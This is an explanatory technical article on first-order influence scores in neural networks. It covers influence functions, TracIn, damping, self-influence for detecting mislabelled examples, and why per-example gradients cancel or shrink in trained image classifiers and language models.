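# Why first-order influence scores shrink in trained neural networks

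## What a first-order influence score measures

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect what a machine-learning model does. Its main tool is the influence score, a number that estimates how much one training example changed the model's behaviour on one test example, which is the example whose prediction one wants to explain. People use these scores to find labelling errors and to trace strange predictions back to the data behind them. The idea comes from robust statistics, where work on regression in the 1970s and 1980s dealt with very small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

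Most influence scores for neural networks multiply the gradients of two examples. Near the end of training, those gradients tend to be small and their products even smaller, so many scores are close to zero. The harm this does depends on what the score is meant to estimate and how one checks it.

### The leave-one-out effect

If a picture of a deer is labelled "horse" in the training set, a large enough network will learn the wrong label. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, deliberately mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They trained a network on the correct labels, gave 10% of the training images the wrong label that network rated most likely, and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%, but accuracy on the training set was 99.6%,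 so the network had fitted nearly all of the false labels.

The direct way to find out what the deer did to the network is to delete it, train again and compare. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z on a test example z′ is the resulting change in loss:

L(z′, θ₋z) − L(z′, θ̂)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits the label. The parameters θ̂ come from training on the full dataset, and θ₋z from training on everything except z. A positive value means that removing z raises the loss on z′, so z had been helping. For the deer, we would expect a slightly negative effect on other pictures of deer and a large positive effect on the picture itself, since little else in the training set supports calling it a horse.

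Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that computing this for a whole training set takes one training run per example plus one with all the data. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,001 runs, and more in practice, because two runs on identical data give somewhat different networks and the experimenter has to average over that variation. Garima and colleagues raise another problem with the definition, which is that deleting either of two near-copies of a picture is likely to change nothing, even when the pair together matters a good deal.

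### The influence function

Koh and Liang replace the retraining with a formula that uses the per-example gradient g and the Hessian H. The gradient g is the slope of the loss on one example with respect to each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its curvature is large in directions where the loss climbs steeply on both sides and close to zero in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The derivation starts from a stationary point, a parameter setting at which the per-example gradients average to zero.

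Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ minimise it. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

Now approximate both gradients by straight lines around θ̂, and drop the terms that contain ε multiplied by Δ, which are tiny:

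∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + εg ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ is a stationary point. That leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g, and putting in ε = −1/n gives the parameter shift from deleting z:

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹g

To get the effect on the test example, take the product of this shift with the test example's own gradient, g′:

predicted change in test loss ≈ (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹g

The formula is easiest to check by hand when the model is an average. Suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ̂ to the mean of the data, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for x is θ̂ − x. With 100 examples whose mean is 5, the formula predicts that deleting an example with the value 15 shifts θ̂ by −10/100, or −0.1. The true shift is −10/99, about −0.101.

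The inverse Hessian makes the score depend on the rest of the training set. If the gradient g points in a direction where the other examples tightly constrain the parameters, the curvature is high and deleting z shifts the parameters only slightly. A gradient of the same size in a flat direction produces a large shift.

The sign and scale of influence scores differ from paper to paper. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to z, which puts a minus sign in front of the product. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the leave-one-out sign and mentions the flip in a footnote. A positive score therefore marks a harmful example under the first convention and a helpful one under the second. Many papers also leave out the factor 1/n. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps it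 in the derivation but drops it from the score. With a million training examples, dropping it makes every score a million times larger, so the absolute size of a published score means little by itself.

### Damping

The derivation needs a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and neural networks usually have neither. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural network losses often have flat or negatively curved directions, and that few people train the networks to convergence. If the curvature in some direction is zero, H⁻¹ does not exist, and if it is nearly zero, H⁻¹g becomes very large.

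The standard fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. A direction with curvature h then contributes in proportion to 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. This hardly changes the contribution of high-curvature directions and limits that of flat ones. Much recent work also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss function but not that of the network, and so never has negative curvature. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses this damped form for language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

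Koh and Liang tested how well the formula predicts the effect of retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest scores. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 with λ = 0.01. That result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because it covered only the 100 highest-scoring images and continued training from the trained parameters instead of starting from scratch.

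Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is mathematically the same as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. A damped score therefore predicts what happens when training resumes from θ̂ with that penalty. Leave-one-out retraining from a random start is a different experiment, and in a network with many equally good solutions it can reach a different solution. They split the mismatch between scores and retraining into five parts. Most of it came from the different starting point, the penalty and training that had stopped early. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller.

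Stopping training early does limited damage to comparisons between examples. If θ̂ is near a minimum but not at one, ∇R(θ̂) stays in the derivation and adds a term, −H⁻¹∇R(θ̂), to the predicted shift. Koh and Liang observe that this term is the same whichever example is removed.

### TracIn

Garima and colleagues avoid the Hessian by tracking the loss during training. A stochastic gradient descent step on example z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηg. To first order, this lowers the loss on z′ by η g·g′. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a positive product means the training step lowers the test loss.

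Adding up these reductions over every step that used z gives the score TracIn. Few people store the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ·g′ᵢ, for checkpoints i = 1, …, k

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that stage. On a small network for handwritten digits, the first-order estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in test loss, so the approximation is good for a single step. The choice of checkpoints costs more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the full step-by-step score better than the last one did.

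TracIn divides the total fall in the loss on z′ during training among the training examples. Before any approximation, their scores add up to that fall. This is different from estimating the leave-one-out effect, which would be roughly zero for each of two near-copies, even though TracIn gives each a share. TracIn also needs no stationary point. Computed only at the final model, it reduces to the product g·g′, which Sindlinger and colleagues treat as an influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian.

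### Self-influence

Setting z′ = z gives a training example's self-influence, which is its estimated effect on its own loss. The influence function becomes (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹g, and TracIn becomes a sum of squared gradient lengths, each multiplied by its learning rate. Neither can be negative when H is damped so that its curvature is positive in every direction.

Hammoudeh and Lowd equate self-influence with memorisation. A network can usually classify an ordinary picture of a horse without having trained on it, but it is unlikely to label the deer a horse unless that example was in the training set. Mislabelled examples should therefore rank near the top by self-influence. Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 training emails after flipping the spam label on 10% of them. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. In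 the CIFAR-10 experiment, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its ranking. Influence functions placed fewer than half of them there, though both methods used only the last layer of the network.

### "Second-order" and "pre-trained"

The literature uses "first-order" and "second-order" in two ways. Some writers call influence functions second-order because they use second derivatives. But the score g′ᵀH⁻¹g is linear in each gradient when H is held fixed. In this sense, influence functions and TracIn both give first-order scores, but only influence functions correct for curvature.

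The other meaning refers to how many terms of the approximation are kept. The derivation above stops at g′·Δ, which is linear in the parameter shift Δ. The next term in the expansion of the test loss is ½ΔᵀH′Δ, where H′ is the Hessian of the loss on the test example. This term grows with the square of the shift, so doubling g quadruples it. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) uses "second-order" in this sense, although it applies it to how the parameters respond to removing a group of examples.

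The term "pre-trained" can mislead readers who know it from language models, where it refers to the first long stage of training on general text. *GEX*, a 2023 conference paper by Kim, Kim and Yang, uses it for image classifiers that have finished training on the task being studied. Its first example is a network trained on handwritten digits, a tenth of which have corrupted labels. Sindlinger and colleagues study pretraining in the language-model sense, with models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of text. In the *GEX* sense, a claim about "pre-trained gradients" applies to networks at the end of training, whatever they were trained on.

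### How researchers judge the scores

The test that takes the least compute is to corrupt some labels, rank the training set by self-influence and check how high the corrupted examples rank. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A random ranking gives about 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For each mislabelled example, one computes the fraction of examples that are mislabelled from the top of the ranking down to and including it, then averages these fractions. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.1.

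AUC and average precision can differ widely. For TracIn on CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, Kim and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 but an average precision of 0.43. There are nine clean images for every mislabelled one, so an AUC of 0.90 means that a mislabelled image ranks below 4,500 clean ones on average, almost as many as the 5,000 mislabelled images in the dataset. Someone checking labels by hand in ranked order would have to look through many clean images to find the mislabelled ones.

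Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by a million would change neither. Small scores are therefore a separate problem from a wrong ranking, and are not by themselves evidence of one.

Label detection is also a narrow task. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) argue in *TRAK* that results on such a task may depend too much on its particulars, and that comparing scores with leave-one-out effects instead can take too much computation for large models. They propose the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The experimenter trains a model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and records its output on a chosen test example. The predicted output for each subset is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. Between 100 and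 500 trained models are usually enough.

Multiplying every score by the same positive factor does not change the LDS either, because the subset sums stay in the same order. Unlike the AUC, however, the LDS depends on the relative sizes of the scores. Two methods can rank every training example identically and still predict different orders for the subsets if one method gives a few examples most of the total score.

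Because the subsets differ in many examples, the changes in output are larger than those from a single deletion and easier to distinguish from the variation between training runs. That variation still adds noise to the measured outputs, so a low LDS can result from noise as well as from errors in the scores. Wang and colleagues reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings by computing the product with the inverse Hessian more accurately, and often about 0.6 after averaging the scores from several trained models. On a convolutional network, the LDS of the averaged scores rose from 0.25 with an approximation of the Hessian that takes less computation to 0.6 with theirs.

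## Why the gradients of a trained network average to zero, and when each one is small

At a stationary point, the per-example gradients average to zero, even if individual gradients are large. An example's gradient becomes small once the network fits that example confidently, which can happen far from a stationary point. Papers on influence scores often conflate these two facts, but a small gradient shrinks the individual scores computed from it, whereas cancellation constrains only their sum.

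### Gradients that cancel

The one-number model from the previous section, whose gradient on an example x is θ − x, shows the cancellation. Training it on the two examples −1 and 1 gives θ̂ = 0, where the gradients are +1 and −1. They average to zero, but neither is small. Both examples matter, since deleting either one moves θ̂ to the other.

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a less symmetrical case. With the examples −3, −3 and 9, the minimum is at 1 and the gradients there are 4, 4 and −8. Private training limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, partly by shortening any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. With a maximum of 1, the three gradients become 1, 1 and −1. They no longer cancel, because cancellation depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. Their average is 1/3, so the next training step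 moves the model away from its minimum.

The scores inherit this cancellation. The total influence of all n training examples on one test example is

Σᵢ (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ = g′ᵀH⁻¹ · (average of the gᵢ) = 0

The test gradient g′ and the matrix H⁻¹ are the same in every term, so they factor out of the sum and leave the average gradient, which is zero. This argument doesn't depend on the Hessian, so the sum is also zero with a damped Hessian, a Gauss–Newton matrix or the plain product g·g′ at the final model. TracIn is an exception because it includes checkpoints from earlier in training, when the gradients did not yet cancel.

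At a stationary point, the positive and negative scores for any test example cancel out, so their average is zero for every dataset. A zero average is therefore not evidence that the examples have little influence. The spread of the scores is more informative.

The effect of deleting a group of examples can be predicted by adding up their scores. The identity implies that the predicted effects of deleting one half of the training set and deleting the other half are equal in size and opposite in sign. In practice, deleting either half would probably raise the test loss. The LDS does not penalise this error, because it only ranks subsets of equal size against each other.

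The identity does not apply to self-influence, because the test gradient is each example's own gradient and so differs between examples. When the matrix is positive definite, self-influence scores are never negative, so they sum to zero only if every gradient is zero.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Most networks train with weight decay, which adds a penalty such as (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss to keep the parameters small. At the minimum of the combined objective, the gradient of the penalty balances the average gradient of the examples:

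average of the gᵢ = −γθ̂

The scores on a test example now add up to −γ g′ᵀH⁻¹θ̂, where H includes the curvature of the penalty. This total is usually not zero. Bae and colleagues count the penalty as part of each example's loss, so each gradient becomes gᵢ + γθ̂ and the scores again add up to zero. But a perfectly fitted example then has a gradient of γθ̂ instead of zero.

The identity also fails when training stops early. If the average gradient at the final parameters is ∇R(θ̂), the scores add up to g′ᵀH⁻¹∇R(θ̂). One further step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation, would change the parameters by −H⁻¹∇R(θ̂). To first order, that step would lower the test loss by the sum of the scores. A clearly positive total therefore indicates that the network could still have learned something that would help on this test example.

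### Gradients that vanish

What makes a single gradient small is the way the loss depends on the network's output. A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities p. Let y be the label written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the logits is p − y. The chain rule then gives the per-example gradient:

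g = Jᵀ(p − y)

The matrix J holds the sensitivity of each logit to each parameter. The gradient is thus the prediction error multiplied by the network's sensitivity.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The error vector has an entry of −0.01 for that class, and its other entries are positive and add up to 0.01. Its length is between 0.01 and 0.0142, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes. For an example where the correct class has a probability of 0.2, the length is at least 0.8. If the network is about equally sensitive on both examples, the second gradient is roughly eighty times longer than the first. Sensitivity varies between examples, so the loss alone does not determine the size of a gradient, except that the gradient is zero when the error is zero.

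In the extreme case, a large network trained with squared error fits every training example exactly. Every per-example gradient is then zero, and so is every score computed at the final model. Deleting an example and continuing training from there changes nothing, because the network already fits all the others. A score of zero is therefore correct for continued training, though it may be wrong for retraining from a random start.

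Cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the logits grow but never reaches it while they are finite, so gradients on well-fitted examples keep shrinking for as long as training continues.

### A logistic model with one parameter

A logistic model shows how fast this shrinking goes. Give the model one parameter θ, let every example have the input 1 and the label 1, and stop training when θ = m. The number m is the margin, which measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. The probability of the wrong label is 1/(1 + eᵐ), and since the input is 1, this is also the size of the slope. The Hessian is

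eᵐ/(1 + eᵐ)²

which is close to e⁻ᵐ for large m. The plain product of two gradients is 1/(1 + eᵐ)², or about e⁻²ᵐ. Dividing it by the Hessian leaves exactly e⁻ᵐ. The table gives these quantities without the factor 1/n.

| Margin m | Size of the slope | Plain product | Divided by the Hessian | Divided by the Hessian plus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0067 | 0.0027 |
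| 10 | 0.000045 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

As the margin rises from 5 to 10, the plain product falls by a factor of about 22,000, while the Hessian-corrected score falls by a factor of 148. The correction helps because it divides by the curvature, which shrinks along with the slopes, so the division cancels one of the two small factors.

Damping undoes most of this. At a margin of 10, the curvature is about 220 times smaller than a damping constant of 0.01, so the damped score is approximately the plain product divided by 0.01. This score falls by a factor of about 13,000 between margins of 5 and 10. Koh and Liang used a damping constant of 0.01 for their convolutional network, and Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for theirs. In this model, a constant of 0.001 would give a score of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at a margin of 10, which is still less than a twentieth of the undamped value.

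This model is far from a stationary point, and its loss would keep falling if training continued. Its gradients are tiny, but they all have the same sign, so they do not cancel and their average is as large as each of them. The gradients of the two-example model are larger and do cancel.

Both effects appear when one label out of a hundred is wrong. In this example every input is still 1, 99 examples are labeled 1, and one is labeled 0. At the minimum of the loss, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label 1. Each of the 99 correctly labeled examples has a gradient of −0.01 and the mislabeled one has a gradient of 0.99, so the gradients sum to zero. The mislabeled example's self-influence, computed as the plain product of gradients, is 9,801 times that of a correctly labeled one. Correcting for curvature doesn't change this ratio, because the model has only one parameter and its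 Hessian is a single number that divides every score.

Unlike a one-parameter model, a large network can fit the wrong label, as the CIFAR-10 experiment in the previous section showed. Even mislabelled images can then have small errors, and how well self-influence separates them from clean images depends on how much smaller the errors on the clean images are.

### Projecting gradients on random directions

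To measure the distribution of gradients in a trained classifier, Kim and colleagues trained VGGNet, a convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits with 10% of the labels corrupted. A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so its distribution can't be plotted directly. Instead, they drew five random directions in parameter space and, for each direction, plotted a histogram of the components of every training example's gradient. All five histograms are centred on zero.

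They explain the centring by the stationary-point condition. However, they trained with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005, so the average gradient of the examples need not have been exactly zero even at a minimum. The histograms are consistent with the weaker claim that the average is small compared with the spread.

They also concluded that the components follow a Gaussian distribution, because a normality test gave p-values of 0.00 in all five directions. This conclusion seems backwards, because a p-value near zero is normally a reason to reject the Gaussian. They cite Smirnov's 1948 table for judging the fit of observed distributions, which suggests that they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In that test, the p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed, assuming that the data follow a Gaussian.

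With tens of thousands of examples, the test detects even slight departures from a Gaussian, so the rejection does not measure how large the departure is. The shape of the error p − y gives a better idea. If the network fits most clean digits confidently, their gradients cluster near zero, while the examples it fits badly form long tails on both sides. The distribution then has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Similarly, Chen and colleagues consider a mixture of two symmetric distributions, one with mean zero, as a possible description of a network that classifies most examples well.

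The Gaussian claim matters because Kim and colleagues use it to argue that products of gradients hide influential examples. They cite Chen and colleagues for a similar observation about normality, but that paper examined symmetry, and many symmetric distributions are not Gaussian. Chen and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with private training and projected the per-example gradients onto random planes. The projected gradients were asymmetric before training and became increasingly symmetric over the epochs. On MNIST, all eight random projections they tried showed this symmetry after nine epochs.

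They also measured the angle between each example's gradient and the average gradient. The cosines were spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so about half of the examples had gradients pointing against the average, as expected when the average is small compared with the individual gradients. *Improving Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients* (2021) reproduced the approximate symmetry on CIFAR-10, with qualitatively the same result in ten repetitions. Both studies used private training, which clips gradients and adds random noise to every step, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary training. Chen and colleagues warn that other architectures may behave differently, and mention LSTMs, an older type of language model, for which earlier work found that a much higher clipping limit works best.

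### Gaussian or heavy-tailed gradients

A longer dispute concerns the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which is the difference between the gradient of a random batch and the gradient of the full training set. Theorists often assume that this noise is Gaussian, because averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that it is heavy-tailed instead. They proposed that it follows a stable distribution, which keeps its shape when independent copies are added together. The Gaussian is stable, but all other stable distributions have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. In every setting they tried, they found the noise highly non-Gaussian.

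In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) tested whether the noise is Gaussian using random projections, as Kim and colleagues later did on a smaller scale. Every 100 training steps they drew 1,000 batches, projected the noise of each onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard tests of normality. They note that a small p-value counts against the Gaussian. The result depended on the batch size. With batches of 4,096 images the noise looked Gaussian throughout training, with 256 it looked Gaussian only early in training, and with 32 it never did.

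This pattern is hard to reconcile with infinite variance. If the noise in small batches followed a heavy-tailed stable distribution, the noise in large batches would too, because a sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same shape. Panigrahi and colleagues also objected that the method Şimşekli and colleagues used to measure the tails assumes a stable distribution and independent gradient entries, although the entries are not independent in a large network. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) adds that image data have a limited range, so the noise cannot have infinite tails. For a fixed network and a finite training set, the variance must be finite because there are only finitely many gradients.

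*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022), which tries to reconcile the two camps, also found that larger batches bring the noise closer to a Gaussian. It describes a smaller p-value as a better fit to the Gaussian, as Kim and colleagues do, so readers may want to check each paper's convention before relying on its numbers.

Influence scores use the gradients of single examples. The batch results are fairly strong evidence that these gradients are not Gaussian, because an average of independent Gaussian vectors is also Gaussian, and batches of 32 failed the tests. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows this directly for one randomly chosen output-layer weight in one network. The distribution of that weight's gradient over individual training images has two peaks. After averaging over batches of 30 images, it has a single,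 slightly skewed peak. In image classifiers, per-example gradients most likely have a finite variance, are roughly symmetric late in training and are not Gaussian.

### Gradients in language models

Image classifiers can drive the error on nearly every training example towards zero, but language models usually cannot. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and most contexts allow several continuations. Unless the model memorises a text, at the end of training it will still split its probability among several candidates for many of the text's tokens.

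*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient in the output layer along these lines. If q is the true distribution of the next token in a given context, the prediction error is

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

The term p − q is the mismatch between the model and the data, which training can remove. The term q − y comes from the randomness of the text, and training on fresh text cannot remove it. Suppose two words are equally likely after some phrase, and a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5. The error is then −0.5 on the logit of the word that comes next and +0.5 on the logit of the other. Over many occurrences these errors average to zero, but each one still has a size of 0.5. The gradients of a perfect language model would thus cancel without being small, as in the two-example model.

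The same work shows that late in training, the batch-averaged gradient in the output layer gets smaller as the batch size increases. We would expect this if most of each example's gradient is noise that averages out.

Tokens that the model predicts with confidence have small gradients, as well-fitted images do. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines this in reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and training makes each token more or less likely depending on a reward. A token's gradient has the same form there as in ordinary training, apart from a weight that reflects the reward. The paper proves that the size of the gradient with respect to any layer's activations lies between two multiples of 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave to that token. The proof assumes that no layer shrinks gradients to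 nothing or enlarges them without limit as it passes them back. It doesn't cover gradients with respect to parameters, but in the paper's measurements on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, those were roughly proportional to 1 − π.

In one of their experiments, they made a training update using only the tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update using only those high-probability tokens did. So a prediction can shift considerably even when its own gradient is small, because the large gradients of other tokens change the parameters it depends on.

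Influence studies of language models usually treat a whole passage as one example. The passage's gradient combines the gradients of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the tokens that surprise the model contribute most. The combined gradient is close to zero only if the model confidently predicts almost the whole passage, as it might with memorised text or a standard licence notice. Gradient-based scores rank such passages as uninfluential, a tendency called the low-loss penalty.

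The stationary-point condition is doubtful for these models too. Developers generally stop pretraining after a planned amount of data, whether or not the average gradient has reached zero. Bae and colleagues separated five causes of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining. Stopping before convergence contributed the most in their language model, a two-layer Transformer trained for ten epochs on the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. In a simple image classifier, this part of the mismatch shrank with more epochs of training.

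They also describe an experiment that influence functions can approximate even when the network has not converged. It replaces the original labels in the training loss with the model's own predictions, which makes the current parameters a minimum by construction. It then removes the example of interest, using its real label, and measures how the parameters change. This replacement does not imply the zero-sum identity, because the scores still use gradients computed from the real labels.

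He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept this problem in *ZOIF*, which uses only forward passes through the model to estimate influence scores for choosing fine-tuning data. They state that the classical interpretation requires a stationary point, and that one could first train the model on the reference data to get closer to one. They skip this step to save computation, and accurately describe the result as a local proxy for influence at the given checkpoint. The score is still useful as a measure of similarity between gradients, but it lacks the derivation that links it to deleting an example.

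### The gradient noise scale

How nearly the gradients of a model cancel is something one can measure. The gradient noise scale is the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

The noise scale is the ratio tr(Σ)/|G|², where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the average squared distance of the per-example gradients from G. At an exact stationary point, G is zero and the ratio is infinite, provided the individual gradients are not all zero. In the logistic model where every example is the same, the ratio is zero, although every gradient is tiny. The noise scale therefore measures how much the individual gradients cancel and does not measure their size.

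Engineers use the noise scale, tr(Σ)/‖G‖², to choose batch sizes. Here G is the average gradient and Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients. The gradient of a random batch of B examples has an expected squared length of ‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B, so the signal (the first term) equals the noise (the second) when B equals the noise scale. Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations that can be solved for ‖G‖² and tr(Σ). Training on several processors already provides both measurements, one from a single processor's gradient and one from the average over all of them. Influence scores use per-example gradients, the case B = 1. A typical per-example gradient is longer than the average gradient by a factor of about the square root of the noise scale.

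*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the noise scale measured in 433 training runs. The language models had 22 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. Their noise scale rose as the loss fell, and in well-tuned runs it ended between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. Models of different sizes had similar values at the same loss. The noise scale reached tens of thousands of images for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stayed in the hundreds for image-generating diffusion models. Raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured value by nearly a factor of ten for the same model and data.

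At 2,048 tokens per passage, 500,000 to 1 million tokens is about 240 to 490 passages. A typical passage's gradient would then be roughly 16 to 22 times longer than the average gradient, so the gradients would cancel substantially when averaged, but far from completely.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found much lower noise scales for the OLMo language models, which have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also directly measured how large a batch can get before training suffers. This limit levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, and the noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower. The noise scale was therefore a few dozen documents or fewer, so the gradient of a typical document would be only a few times longer than the average gradient. Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale is lower than the largest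 efficient batch size for language models, but by much less. The two studies used different models, data and training settings, and it is not clear which of these explains the gap. By either study's figures, the average gradient is too large to ignore when adding up scores over a whole training set.

The noise scale also helps in interpreting the histograms of Kim and colleagues. Along a random direction, the distance between a histogram's centre and zero is typically the histogram's width divided by the square root of the noise scale. For a classifier with a noise scale of 10,000 images, this is 1% of the width, which is too small to notice by eye. Histograms that appear to centre on zero can therefore come from a network that is still some way from a stationary point.

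*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studies the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints. It estimates how much each training passage's gradient update moved the model towards its final parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined, as did the spread between passages. The share of passages whose updates moved the model away from its final parameters was at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps and rose to 8–10% near the end.

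Part of the late decline is due to the falling learning rate, which shrinks every update but does not change the signs of the contributions. At a stationary point, the updates of all passages would add up to zero, and so would their estimated contributions, which are linear in the updates. About nine passages in ten still moved the model in the same general direction, so the model had probably not reached such a point. The exact shares are uncertain because the estimate treats training as plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates.

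## The view that multiplying gradients hides influential examples

Kim and colleagues argue that the form of gradient-based self-influence scores hides influential examples. Such a score uses the same gradient twice, so it is a quadratic function of that gradient. They argue that when the gradients of a trained network cluster around zero, the scores of mislabelled examples fall into a single group with the rest, although retraining would show them as a separate group. Their method, GEX, replaces the gradients with measured changes in the loss. In their experiments, GEX detects wrong labels far better than gradient-based scores do, but it is less clear that those scores did worse because they multiply gradients.

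### One peak or two

Self-influence has the form gᵀMg, where M is the inverse Hessian or, for the plain product, the identity matrix. The GEX paper states in Proposition 3.1 that if the gradients of all training examples come from one stable distribution, the distribution of these scores has a single peak. If the gradients are Gaussian, the scores follow a generalised chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables.

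With one parameter, the gradients cluster around zero and squaring makes the negative ones positive, so scores are most common near zero and become steadily rarer as they increase. With more parameters, the score is a sum of many squares. The peak of the distribution then moves away from zero, but there is still only one peak.

Deleting an ordinary picture from the training set and retraining hardly changes the loss on that picture, while deleting a mislabelled one, such as the deer, raises its loss sharply. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, the leave-one-out effects may therefore have two peaks, a large one near zero and a smaller one well away from it.

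Kim and colleagues show this on a dataset small enough for full retraining. They placed 30 points of each class on two circles and added ten points at the centre, close to many points of the opposite class. They trained a small network on all 70 points, then retrained it with each point left out in turn. The leave-one-out effects formed two groups, and the ten central points made up the higher one. Scores from an influence function with a damping constant of 100 formed a single group in which the central points overlapped with the others.

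The overlap was slight, however. The influence function had an AUC of 0.995, so it ranked the central point above the ordinary one in 597 of the 600 possible pairs. The ranking was this accurate even though the scores had one peak and the largest were about 0.008, compared with retraining effects of up to about 0.25.

### How GEX works

GEX starts from another way of writing the influence function. Suppose we shift the parameters of the trained network by a random amount δ, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹. To first order, the loss on z changes by g·δ and the loss on z′ by g′·δ. The average product of the two changes is

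E[(g·δ)(g′·δ)] = gᵀ E[δδᵀ] g′ = gᵀH⁻¹g′

This is the influence function without the factor 1/n. So two examples have a large influence on each other if their losses tend to rise and fall together when the parameters vary. Statisticians call this Gaussian the Laplace approximation and use it to describe which parameter values are plausible given the training data.

The formula uses gradients only because it approximates each loss with a straight line, so Kim and colleagues tried using the actual changes in loss instead. This made the ranking on the two circles much worse. With a damping constant of 0.01, the AUC was 0.07 and the scores were on the order of 10¹¹. With a constant of 100, the AUC was zero, meaning that every ordinary point ranked above every central one.

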